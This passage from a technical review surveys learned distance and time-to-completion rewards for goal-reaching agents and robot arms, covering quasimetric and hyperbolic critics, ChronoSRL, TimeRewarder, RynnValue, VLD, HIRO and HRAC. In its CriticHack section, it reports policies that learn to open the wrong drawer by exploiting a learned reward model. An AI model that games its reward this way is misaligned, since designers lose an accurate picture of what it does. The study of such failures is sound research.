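Three methods from 2025 try to learn optimal distances from recorded behaviour, each in a different way. They were all tested on OGBench, a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from recordings alone. It includes mazes for the ant and a simulated humanoid, and tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. The "navigate" recordings show long trips through a maze. The "stitch" recordings show only short trips, so the agent has to combine several to reach a distant goal.

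*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* starts from the successor distance of the recorded behaviour and adds two conditions. The first is that choosing an action takes no time, so the distance from a state $s$ to the pair $(s,a)$ is zero. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $s$ to the goal is then at most the distance from $(s,a)$ to the goal for any available action $a$, including the best one.

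The second condition links each action to its possible results:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)}=\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big]$$

This formula averages discounted chances of arrival, so it handles the pit correctly. Entering the hatch leads half the time to (0,1), one step from the goal, and otherwise to the pit. With $\gamma=0.99$, the right-hand side is $0.99\times(0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0)=0.490$, the same as before. The training loss combines the contrastive comparison with penalties for breaking either condition, and the network enforces the triangle inequality.

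The paper proves that repeatedly applying these conditions gives the optimal successor distance if the recorded policy covers every state and action. It reports improvements over contrastive methods on stitching tasks and over earlier quasimetric methods in noisy environments with many dimensions.

The proof also requires that the initial distances never be shorter than the optimal ones, which matters for an agent behind a wall. If the first estimate puts (0,0) 2 steps from the goal when the route takes 22, applying the conditions repeatedly won't correct it, because the triangle inequality can only shorten the distance from one state to another, and the link to an action's results changes only distances that start from a state and an action. In practice, the contrastive comparison has to make the estimated distance between the two sides of the wall long, and it can do that only if the recordings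 include both sides.

*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* deals with long trips. Updating the distance from one state to the next passes information back one step at a time, and errors can build up on the way. The method instead compares a state and action with a waypoint $w$ that came $k$ steps later in the same recording:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)}\;\leftarrow\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{k}\,e^{-d(w,g)}\big]$$

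The training loss pulls the left side towards the right side for randomly chosen waypoints, some only one step away. If the waypoints are 50 steps ahead on average, information from a goal 4,000 steps away needs about 80 updates to travel back instead of 4,000.

The distance includes any wandering on the way to the waypoint, which weakens the paper's guarantee. With full coverage and a separate table entry for every state and action, the new policy is at least as good as the recorded one, but it may not be the best.

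The method outperformed earlier ones on OGBench tasks of up to 4,000 steps, and it joined separately recorded skills on a real robot arm. Single-step updates alone were not enough to learn a good distance. The learned distance should also satisfy the condition that choosing an action takes no time. The paper reports that simpler penalties for this condition can fail, because a network can satisfy it by mapping every state and action to the same point, which makes all distances zero. The paper's penalty, $(e^{-d(s,(s,a))}-1)^2$, is gentler on small violations to avoid this collapse.

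### A slope condition that straight lines also satisfy

QRL limits the distance only along recorded transitions. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* replaces this limit with a condition on the slope of the distance at each sampled state:

$$\|\nabla_s\,d(s,g)\|=1$$

In continuous time, the time remaining on the best route falls by one second per second. If the agent can move in any direction at speed 1, its best direction is straight down the slope of $d$, so the slope must be 1. This is the Eikonal equation. The loss pushes states and goals apart, as QRL's does, and penalizes any slope other than 1. It needs only possible states and goals, which a designer can sample from a map without recording any trips.

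Straight-line distance satisfies this condition too. In the two corridors, its slope is 1 everywhere except at the goal, where it is undefined. Route distance has the same slope almost everywhere in free space, so the condition doesn't distinguish between them. Only the term that pushes states and goals apart favours route distance, because it is longer. To represent route distance, the network's output has to rise from 0 at the goal to 22 just across the wall. The loss permits this jump if all the sampled states lie in free space, but networks tend to learn smooth functions more easily.

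The assumption about movement is also false for many robots. A car at rest in the mountain-car valley can't immediately drive uphill at full speed, and its route depends on velocity as well as position. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may not suit every task, but the method outperformed QRL in its experiments, even with complex dynamics.

A hierarchical version breaks up long trips to reduce these problems. According to the paper, it achieved the best results so far on OGBench's navigation tasks. On robot-arm tasks, it improved on QRL but only matched methods that use temporal-difference learning. The researchers also measured how well their agents avoided collisions, which a success rate alone does not measure. Collisions matter here because an agent might mistake a wall for a shortcut.

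### Straight lines inside the network

The 2026 experiments show that a learned distance can recreate the straight-line error even when the reward does not include straight-line distance.

In the Ant U5-Maze, a long U-shaped corridor, the flat-space critics that Klein and colleagues tested tended to direct the agent towards the wall. An ideal critic would straighten the U by placing its learned points, called embeddings, along a line. Flat space can contain such a line, but this layout is difficult to learn from coordinates in which the two arms of the U lie side by side.

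Klein and colleagues replaced flat space with hyperbolic space, where distances grow much faster away from the centre. For two points at the same distance $r$ from the centre, in directions that differ by an angle $\theta$, the distance $D$ between them satisfies

$$\cosh(\sqrt{c}\,D)=\cosh^2(\sqrt{c}\,r)-\sinh^2(\sqrt{c}\,r)\cos\theta$$

where $c$ is the strength of the curvature. Suppose both points are 10 units from the centre, in directions 10 degrees apart. In flat space they are 1.7 units apart. In hyperbolic space with $c=0.5$, the value Klein and colleagues used for most of their experiments, they are 13.1 apart. A network can therefore place the two sides of a wall in slightly different directions and still give them a large distance. This may explain why the change helps in an unbranched corridor.

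Klein and colleagues emphasize that hyperbolic space suits branching routes. If three dead-end corridors each run 10 units from a junction, the route from one end to another is 20 units. When each end is kept 10 units from the junction, flat space can separate all three ends by at most 17.3 units, while hyperbolic space with $c=0.5$ can separate them by 19.6.

The researchers compared about 81,000 pairs of trips in the Ant U5-Maze to check whether the critics had learned more than straight-line distance. The two trips in each pair were about equally long in a straight line, but their routes differed in length by at least 10 units. Ranking these trips by straight-line distance is about as accurate as guessing. Hyperbolic critics assigned the larger distance to the longer route more often than flat ones did.

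Performance improved most in the humanoid mazes. In the Humanoid U-Maze, a hyperbolic agent with 64 layers was at the goal for about 240 steps of each attempt, compared with about 100 for a flat agent with up to 1,024 layers. The hyperbolic agent also used a thirteenth as many parameters and trained about 12 times as fast. Klein and colleagues took the flat agent's score from an earlier paper and didn't rerun it. In their own runs, flat agents with up to 64 layers rarely stayed at the goal.

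The flat agents' mistake was visible in their movement. In one successful attempt, a 16-layer agent ran at the wall, vaulted over it, landed in the goal area and fell, which ended the episode. The straight line was therefore a possible route for the humanoid, but a poor one for an agent that has to stay at its goal. The hyperbolic agents walked along the corridors. Goals behind the inner wall remained difficult for both kinds of agent.

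Klein and colleagues also ran tests on recordings from OGBench. The table shows success rates in percent. The middle column shows results with only the critic changed, and the last shows results with a hyperbolic policy network as well.

| Robot, maze and recordings | Flat | Hyperbolic critic | Hyperbolic critic and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant, navigate | 16.9 | 28.0 | 38.7 |
| Ant, medium, stitch | 43.7 | 80.2 | 77.2 |
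| Ant, large, stitch | 17.6 | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| Humanoid, medium, navigate | 60.2 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| Humanoid, large, navigate | 23.5 | 20.5 | 24.9 |
| Humanoid, giant, navigate | 5.9 | 10.7 | 16.8 |
| Humanoid, medium, stitch | 56.0 | 63.9 | 68.0 |
| Humanoid, large, stitch | 8.9 | 14.4 | 17.7 |

The improvement is uneven, and most of the larger mazes remain largely unsolved. On open ground, the humanoid performed better as the curvature fell, and an almost flat space did as well as a flat one. Curvature did help a simulated ant that had to push a ball across open ground. Klein and colleagues suggest it helped because the ant has to take curved paths to get round the ball. Hyperbolic distance is also symmetric, so it can't represent one-way trips such as the mountain car's.

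### Embeddings that match arrival times

*ChronoSRL* keeps flat space but trains distances on recorded times. If the agent reached a goal after $\tau$ steps, the loss pulls the distance between the two embeddings towards $\tau\log(1/\gamma)$, which is in the same unit as the successor distance. A second loss pushes unreached goals and goals from other trajectories at least 1,000 steps away.

The second loss was necessary in the Ant U4-Maze, where the goal is in a dead end behind a wall. Without it, the learned distance tracked straight-line distance instead of the number of steps remaining. The first loss applies only to pairs that a trajectory connects, so it doesn't prevent the network from placing the two sides of the wall close together. With both losses, the learned distance tracked the remaining steps and hardly depended on straight-line distance. However, it was several times larger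 than the actual number of steps, because the second loss also pushes apart some pairs that are close.

ChronoSRL's policy uses the separate predictions of arrival and time at the goal, not this distance. To explain why, the paper compares two actions that both take 200 steps when they succeed. One succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, but their learned distances are equal because the first loss ignores failures. With the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.999, their successor distances would be about 305 and 2,501 steps.

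The table compares ChronoSRL with contrastive RL, with a contrastive method that plans three actions at a time, and with a survival method that predicts arrival times without training the distances. It shows the percentage of attempts in which an agent with eight-layer networks, trained for 100 million steps, reached the goal at least once.

| Method | Ant U4-Maze | Ant U5-Maze | Ant Big Maze | Ant Hardest Maze | Humanoid, open ground |
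|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoSRL | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 94 |
| Survival | 85 | 50 | 88 | 34 | 94 |
| Contrastive, three actions | 66 | 56 | 92 | 70 | 94 |
| Contrastive | 67 | 39 | 81 | 41 | 93 |

The trained distances account for only part of this lead. Averaged over training, ChronoSRL agents spent 682 of 1,000 steps at the goal in the Ant Hardest Maze, compared with 647 with both distance losses removed. In the Ant U4-Maze, the figures were 801 and 800, even though the distance estimates without those losses partly followed straight-line distance. This error didn't reduce time at the goal there because the policy never used the distance directly.

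When the policy followed the trained distance directly, it spent only about 70 steps at the goal in each of these two mazes. Greedily minimizing a distance also failed on Hartikainen and colleagues' simulated valve task. However, QRL and the successor distance both work when a policy follows them directly. Those methods choose actions using distances that obey the triangle inequality. ChronoSRL's distance from an action to a goal doesn't reflect how often the action fails.

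### One hard goal and no distance reward

The single-goal experiments of Liu, Tang and Eysenbach suggest that an agent may not need an accurate distance. Their contrastive agent learned arm tasks on which a hand-written dense reward had failed. A contrastive critic can be wrong about the distance to a goal the agent has never reached and still send the agent somewhere new, because it comes to rate places the agent has already searched as less similar to the goal.

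Later work supports the claim about exploration, but with limits. On two tasks in which an arm has to push an object, contrastive agents kept the object at its target for several hundred of 1,000 steps, while ChronoSRL and the survival method did so for fewer than 100. The object rarely moves before the arm has learned to push it, so most relabelled goals are already satisfied. Only 3 to 4% of ChronoSRL's training examples on these tasks had an arrival time above zero, which left little for ChronoSRL and the survival method to learn from, since both learn from arrival times.

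In mazes, contrastive agents have improved mainly through larger networks. Klein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which flat contrastive agents learned to follow the route in the Ant U4-Maze only with deep networks. They also note that a contrastive agent using the successor distance did poorly in mazes when it collected its own data, although it did well on recorded data. The triangle inequality can only join trips that the agent has already made. These experiments trained agents on many goals, so they don't directly test Liu and colleagues' single-goal setting.

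Contrastive agents can also get stuck in behaviour that satisfies the goal only for a moment. In *ChronoSRL*'s tests with a simulated Go2 quadruped, the goal was to move at a commanded velocity. The contrastive agents learned to fall in the commanded direction, and their episodes ended after 32 to 41 steps. A robot using only its built-in trotting motion stayed up for 54 steps.

The same agents learned quickly when the task was to climb a box that grew taller with each success. Individual runs reached boxes of up to 25 cm early in training, but agents with networks of four or more layers later regressed. ChronoSRL's box heights rose more slowly, and were still rising at the end of training in 16 of its 20 runs with four or more layers.

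## Robot manipulation with rewards from predicted time to completion

An agent that learns from scratch can't measure the distance to a goal it has never reached. But robots can often learn from recordings that people have already made of the task by operating the robot remotely. These recordings run all the way to the goal, so each frame can be labeled automatically with the number of steps left until completion.

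Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, used these labels to build a reward. They started with PaLI, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on images and text from the web. They then trained it on robot recordings to predict, from the camera images and an instruction, the operator's next action and the number of steps until the operator had carried out the instruction.

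The first prediction gives the robot a policy. The second gives a distance $d(o,g)$, the average predicted number of steps from image $o$ to goal $g$. Each action earns the drop in that prediction:

$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g)$$

The robots then practise:

1. Draw an instruction and run the current policy.
2. End the episode when the predicted number of steps falls below a very small threshold, which counts as success. Otherwise the episode ends when time runs out or a person stops it.
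3. Credit each action with the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it, using $\gamma=0.9$.
4. Make the actions with high totals more likely, discard the data and repeat.

A frozen copy of the model computes the rewards, so they don't change as the policy learns. The researchers found the threshold much more reliable than training the model separately to classify images as success or failure.

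In a simulated task, one robot arm had to insert a peg into a socket held by the other. In one attempt, the arm picked up the peg at an angle that ruled out insertion, and the predicted number of steps to completion stayed high. The prediction fell when the arm dropped the peg, because the arm could then pick it up properly. A reward for bringing the peg closer to the socket could have penalized the arm for dropping it, even though that helped.

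### Practice on blocks and a banana

In the main experiments, a robot pushed blocks around a tabletop to follow instructions such as moving one block to another. The table gives success rates before and after practice.

| Task | Amount of practice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simulated | 10% more robot time | 45% | 75% |
| Blocks, real robots | About 20 hours on 3 or 4 stations | 62–63% | 87–88% |
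| Blocks, simulated, after training on real recordings | 3% more episodes | 22% | 59% |
| Banana, real robots | About 8 hours on 2 stations | 63% | 85% |

In the first task, eight times as many recordings without practice raised success only from 45% to 60%. Practice also needed less labour than recording, because one person could supervise all the real stations, stepping in when a block fell off a table or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for five minutes.

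The recordings contained no bananas, but the policy had already practised on blocks, and it succeeded with the banana 63% of the time before practising on it. A badly aimed push makes a banana spin on the spot, and while practising with the banana the policy learned to push it at the middle or the tips.

None of the policies in the table started out stuck, since even the weakest succeeded in more than a fifth of its attempts. The results therefore show that predicted steps can improve a policy that already works some of the time, but they are much weaker evidence about whether this reward can lead a robot out of a local optimum.

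The reward also depends on what the model learned before it was trained on robot data. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the reward model with a version whose vision and language parts had never been trained together. The original model produced better policies with 20% of the recordings than this version did with 80%.

### Why practice stays near the recordings

The reward is the change in distance, without the factor $\gamma$ that potential-based shaping requires. Omitting $\gamma$ can make standing still the best policy when the distance is straight-line. This problem doesn't arise with accurate step counts, because each step along the demonstrated route receives a reward of 1 and standing still receives 0.

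Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that the missing factor is useful here. Let $V^{\mu}=-d$ be the value of the operators' own policy $\mu$ when each step costs 1. The reward then splits into two parts:

$$r_t=(1-\gamma)\,V^{\mu}(o_{t+1},g)+\big[\gamma V^{\mu}(o_{t+1},g)-V^{\mu}(o_t,g)\big]$$

The bracketed term is ordinary reward shaping. The first part penalizes the robot at every step in proportion to how long the operators would have needed to finish from there, so it steers the robot towards situations that the operators handled well.

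Suppose a robot is 20 steps from its goal by the operators' usual method. A quicker method starts by putting the robot in an awkward position, from which the operators would need 40 steps but the robot needs only 10. With the usual method, the robot earns 1 per step for 20 steps, for a discounted total of 8.8 with $\gamma=0.9$. With the quicker method, it loses 20 on the first step and then earns 4 per step for ten steps, for a discounted total of 3.4. The robot therefore prefers the usual method, although it takes almost twice as long. Without discounting, it would earn 20 with either method.

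The robot can still improve on its recordings. In a small navigation test, the recorded trips passed through five waypoints before heading for the goal, and practice quickly produced nearly direct routes.

But the argument assumes that the predicted distances are right. If the recordings contain no examples of a particular failure, the model has to guess the distance from it to the goal, and if the guess is too low, the reward steers the robot toward that failure. Ghasemipour and colleagues identify the lack of recorded failures and recoveries as a key difficulty. They also found that success rates could fall if practice continued after they had peaked. They don't know the cause, but suggest better rules for when to stop or a stronger restraint on the policy.

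### Distances from video, timestamps and a goal image

Some methods don't need recordings of the robot's actions at all. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network on pairs of frames from videos of successful attempts. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the target is

$$d_{uv}=\frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

which is negative when the second frame comes from earlier in the video. During practice, the agent receives the prediction for each pair of consecutive images, plus a bonus when the task is complete.

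Liu and colleagues tested this reward on ten simulated arm tasks, with 100 videos per task. On nine of them, it gave the highest success rate and the fastest learning, and also beat the environment's hand-written dense reward. The agents reached nearly perfect success on nine tasks within 200,000 steps. The researchers think the hand-written rewards did worse because they give little guidance before the gripper touches the object. On three tasks, one robot video and 20 videos of people worked much better together than either did alone.

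In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model of the same name that predicts how many seconds remain until a robot completes a written instruction. The labels come from the timestamps of more than 7,000 hours of recordings. Since a recording often continues after the task is done, they assign each segment a completion time and label everything after it as zero.

RynnValue reads several frames at once, so it could learn to count frames instead of using their content. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues sample the frames at irregular intervals, shuffle their order and keep the value estimates for different frames from influencing one another. They then use the predictions as a potential for reward shaping. On real robots, the success rate was 72.5% when the robot learned by practising, compared with 52.5% for the strongest alternative. When the robot learned from stored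 data, the rates were 82.5% and 63.8%.

*VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) applies the idea to navigation. Its network compares the robot's current view with a picture of the goal and predicts the number of steps between them, along with a confidence score. The network was trained on about 3,000 hours of real and simulated video. When trained only on the real videos, its output was almost constant, probably because people filmed on a walk often have no particular destination.

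The policy uses VLD's prediction as an input, not as its reward. It trains in simulation on the simulator's own distance, which the researchers distort to mimic VLD's typical errors, such as larger errors when the goal is out of view. VLD then supplies the distance when the robot is deployed. The policy succeeded in 58.7% and 76.2% of attempts in two sets of simulated buildings. Policies trained with generic noise did better before the switch to VLD, but their success rates fell to 4.9% and 11.5% after it. On a real robot, the VLD policy succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 60% for a method that had done better in simulation.

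The policy never trains against VLD's predictions, so it cannot learn to exploit their errors, as a policy trained on a learned reward might.

### Back-and-forth motions, pauses and near misses

A single image can belong to two stages of a task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer, puts something inside and then passes through the same position on its way out. The hand is 4 steps from completion the first time and 1 step the second time. A network given only one image can't distinguish the two stages and predicts the average, 2.5.

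| Moment | True steps left | Predicted steps left | Reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | |
| Hand at the drawer, going in | 4 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| First step of the work | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Second step of the work | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Hand at the drawer, coming out | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |

This creates a local optimum at the drawer, because the agent earns 2.5 for reaching it and loses 0.5 as soon as it starts the work. Comparing pairs of frames doesn't remove it, because the step from the drawer to the work has a target of +1 on the way in and −2 when the network compares the work with the hand's later return. TimeRewarder reduces the error by sampling short intervals more often, but the average reward for the step is still about zero. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network a short history of frames and acknowledge that frequent back-and-forth motion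 remains a limitation.

Pairwise predictions also don't have to sum to zero around a loop. The bicycle agent could earn reward by riding in circles because its rewards didn't sum to zero around a loop. Training on both directions should make the predictions for a step and its reverse cancel, but it doesn't guarantee that predictions cancel around longer loops.

Pauses distort the reward in a different way. Suppose an operator takes 10 steps to bring a peg above a hole, holds it there for 20 and then takes 10 more to insert it. The images during the pause look alike, so the network predicts their average time to completion, 20 steps. Reaching the pause and leaving it then earn 11 each, holding the peg there earns nothing, and every other step earns 1. The robot has a strong reason to leave, so the pause isn't a local optimum, but a policy that can only hover above the hole still collects half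 the total reward.

Slow, correct demonstrations cause more trouble when slow operators also tend to use a particular technique. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a slow execution has more time left than a fast one in the same state of the task. If only the slow, careful operators straighten the peg before inserting it, the model could predict a longer time to completion for a straight peg than for a crooked one.

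Some failed attempts look almost exactly like successful ones. In one that Liu and colleagues examined, an arm made the motion of opening a window without touching the handle. Two earlier reward models scored the motion as progress, while TimeRewarder's estimate rose only when the arm made contact. This was a single example, but a broader test supports it. When the researchers removed the reversed frame pairs from training, performance dropped sharply on two tasks where the robot often fails to grasp the object, because the model scored failed grasps as partial success.

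However, reversed video is an imperfect substitute for real failures. Liang and colleagues note that a drop happens forwards in time, so playing a successful lift backwards doesn't show what a drop looks like.

The camera images may also not show whether a task is finished or only nearly finished. In the peg task, Ghasemipour and colleagues realized that no camera could show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket. They added a small reward from the simulator for true success.

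### Learning to open the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a policy trains against a learned reward. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before this training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

They tested Robometer and RoboReward, two models that score robot videos on how well they follow an instruction. Robometer's published training recipe is the closest to a time-to-completion reward. Its reward combines a penalty for every step with Robometer's estimate of progress, and the episode ends once the model's estimated chance of success is high. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

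| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's estimate of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's recipe with progress | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's true record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate rose every time, so a designer who watched only that number would have missed the problem. The problem also occurred on a real arm. Policies trained on Robometer's estimate opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% for policies trained on true completion.

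The usual check on the reward model would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were easy to recognize because the robot had achieved very little. Robometer scored successes higher only 54% of the time when they were compared with wrong-drawer failures alone.

Luo and colleagues explain the growth in both outcomes with a standard result about policies that maximize reward while paying a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for departing from their initial behaviour. When that penalty is strong, the share $p(c)$ of each outcome $c$ changes according to

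$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)}=\mathbb{E}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the overall average. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Training therefore replaced the other failures, which averaged about 0.18, with both kinds of drawer opening, even though opening the wrong drawer scored lower than opening the right one.

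The rule leads to a check that designers can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It gave the right answer in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they made the prediction before training in seven. In one version of a block-stacking task, it predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong block, and the share of such stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other versions, it predicted no increase, and the wrong stacks disappeared.

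Training more gently only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures, but changing the images that Robometer scored worked. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position, and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, because the images showed it in its original position. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true record of completion. The method requires a simulator during training, though the resulting policies also did well on the real arm.

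Luo and colleagues didn't test TimeRewarder, RynnValue or the reward from Ghasemipour and colleagues. Those rewards may not share Robometer's difficulty telling drawers apart, but a rising success rate wouldn't show whether they do.

### Tests that a clock can pass

Many evaluations check whether a reward model's predictions rise steadily during a successful recording. TimeRewarder scored better on this test than the models it was compared with. But a model that only tracked elapsed time would score perfectly, because time and progress advance together in a successful recording.

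Liang and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from 1,117 videos of robots running learned policies, including failures, and labelled when each robot made or lost progress. They tested 27 evaluators. The first column of the table shows how closely predictions follow elapsed time, and the second shows how well final scores rank the attempts at each task. The last column gives an F1 score for detecting lost progress, which is high only if a model catches most losses and raises few false alarms.

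| Evaluator | Follows elapsed time | Ranks final results | Detects lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock that ignores the video | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.235 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.522 | 0.390 | 0.236 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

RynnValue's predictions track elapsed time less closely than those of most of the other models, which is consistent with its training on shuffled frames. It still detects losses poorly. The smaller version caught 51% of them, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Its ranking of final results was also less impressive here than in its developers' own evaluation. They reported a score of 0.704 for the larger version on a different benchmark, compared with 0.655 for the best model trained on preference labels, which mark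 the better of two attempts.

General-purpose models detected drops and failed releases much more often than they detected neat placements in the wrong location. Liang and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, who found that learned rewards on a real robot were too high for unsafe behaviour and for behaviour that only superficially resembled the task.

Despite these errors, the strongest models rank finished attempts well enough to choose the best one. Training a policy is more demanding, because the policy can learn to produce whatever behavior the model overrates. Liang and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is reliable enough for training.

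RynnValue's gains on real robots show that an unreliable reward can still help. The reward's errors may do little damage when training is short and the policy starts out fairly competent, but longer training gives the policy more chances to exploit them.

None of the tested models could indicate that the camera view was insufficient. When the view showed nothing of the task, most models that compared two images at a time still predicted progress. VLD does output a confidence score, which rose in its developers' examples when part of the goal came into view. However, their main navigation policy uses only the predicted distance.

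## Ant mazes with subgoals: what to pay the low-level policy

Khatib suggested in 1986 that a higher level of control could lead a robot past local minima by setting intermediate goals. A hierarchical agent learns both levels. A high-level policy sets a subgoal every few steps, and a low-level policy moves the robot towards it. The high-level policy receives the task's reward, but the low-level policy needs its own. Many methods penalize it for its straight-line distance from the subgoal, which can recreate the local optima on a smaller scale.

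### HIRO's subgoal reward

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use such a reward in a method called HIRO. A subgoal $g_t$ is a desired change in the robot's position and posture, and the low-level policy receives

$$r_t=-\lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\rVert$$

at every step. Here $s_t+g_t$ is the state that the robot should reach. HIRO recomputes $g$ after each step so that this target stays in the same place until the high-level policy sets a new one.

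Nachum and colleagues consider it important that this reward gives the low-level policy feedback from its first step, before it has reached any subgoal. When they measured the distance in a learned representation instead, the success rate was zero in all three of their navigation tasks.

Because the two levels learn at the same time, the same subgoal comes to produce different movements, which makes old experience misleading. HIRO corrects for this by replacing each stored subgoal with whichever of ten candidates makes the robot's recorded actions most likely under the current low-level policy.

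HIRO's Ant Maze is a U-shaped corridor 8 units wide. The simulated ant starts at (0,0), and in tests its target is at (0,16), at the end of the other arm. The route along the middle of the corridor is 48 units long. The reward, given at each of 500 steps, is the negative of the straight-line distance to the target.

An ant pressed against the wall at (0,4) is 12 units from the target and accumulates a penalty of 6,000 over an episode. The average distance to the target on the walk round is about 14.9 units, so an ant moving at a steady speed gets a smaller total penalty by going if it arrives within about 400 steps. For an ant that fast, reaching the target is best and staying at the wall is only a local optimum. In training, Nachum and colleagues also drew targets from the whole area, so the ant could practise on easier ones.

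Ant Push has a different trap. A movable block sits at (0,8), between the ant at (0,0) and its target at (0,19). If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into the only passage to the target and can't get behind the block to push it back. The ant ends up about 7 units from the target, but it must come within 5 to succeed.

The greedy ant started 19 units from the goal, so it has done well by straight-line distance. On the correct route, the ant first walks left, which raises the distance to 20.6, then goes round the block and pushes it to the right, out of the way.

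HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99% of attempts in Ant Maze and 92% in Ant Push, averaged over ten runs. A policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

A reward based on straight-line distance to the subgoal can work in a maze if the high-level policy places subgoals along the corridor. HIRO limits subgoals to 10 units away in each horizontal direction, but this still allows subgoals on the other side of a wall. For an ant at (0,3), a subgoal at (0,13) is within the limit but lies in the other arm of the U-shaped maze, at least 32 units away by any path the ant can walk.

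### Rescaling the distance

The success of HIRO's reward also depends on its units. Its subgoals cover 15 quantities, including horizontal position, height, orientation and joint angles. The high-level policy can set a target change of up to 10 in each horizontal coordinate, but the limits for the other quantities are between 0.3 and 1. If every error equals its limit, horizontal position accounts for 97% of the squared distance.

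*Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) tested how much this matters by dividing each error by its range, so that all 15 quantities counted equally. Horizontal position then made up only about 13% of the largest squared distance. Over three runs, the ant learned to reach only the nearest of three test goals, at (16,0). (One sentence in the paper attributes this result to the original reward, but that contradicts the figure's caption and the paper's argument.) A version of HIRO that learns its own goal representation reached none of the goals after a similar rescaling.

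HIRO's original reward was therefore mostly for walking to the right place. A designer applying the same formula to a robot whose task depended on posture would have to choose the weights again.

### Two units away, 22 steps away

In the two corridors, an agent at (0,0) is 2 units from a subgoal at (0,2), but the route there takes 22 steps. Suppose the high-level policy sets a new subgoal every 8 steps. Under HIRO's reward, the low-level policy's total penalty over those 8 steps is 16 if it stands still and 40.4 if it walks right. Standing still is optimal because the agent can't reach the subgoal in time, and more training will only make it stand still more consistently. Short-range subgoals help only if the agent can reach them in a few steps.

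Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, limit subgoals in this way. They define the distance $d_{\text{st}}(s,s')$ as the average number of steps to the first arrival at $s'$ under the fastest policy. In a deterministic task, the high-level policy may then choose only from

$$\{\,g\ :\ d_{\text{st}}(s,g)\le k\,\}$$

where $k$ is the number of steps between subgoals. Their method is called HRAC.

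The constraint does not worsen the agent's performance in a deterministic task if the low-level policy always takes a shortest route. Suppose the high-level policy sets the subgoal (0,2) from (0,0) with $k=8$. A perfect low-level policy moves the agent right, and the agent has reached (8,0) when the next subgoal arrives. The high-level policy could have set (8,0) as the subgoal instead, and the agent would have taken the same steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that every subgoal that is too far away has such a replacement.

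With random outcomes, the replacement can change where the agent ends up. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting loss in value by

$$\frac{\mu_k\,k\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. The mismatch rate $\mu_k$ measures how much the probabilities of the final states can change when the agent pursues the replacement instead of the original subgoal. The highest possible value is $kR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the bound says nothing once $\mu_k$ exceeds 0.02.

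The printed proof also has a gap, because it replaces the sum of the differences over all final states with the largest single difference, which can be much smaller. The argument works if $\mu_k$ is defined as the sum, but this makes the bound even weaker. The gap doesn't affect the deterministic result.

### Reachable subgoals with the wrong reward

Both results assume a low-level policy that minimizes the number of steps. In practice, HRAC trains its low-level policy on straight-line distance, as HIRO does. This reward can fail even when the subgoal is within reach.

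Put the agent at (7,0) and the subgoal at (7,2), directly across the wall. The route takes three steps right, two up and three left, so with $k=8$ the constraint allows this subgoal. Standing still for 8 steps costs 16. Walking to the subgoal costs

$$2.24+2.83+3.61+3.16+3+2+1+0\approx 17.8$$

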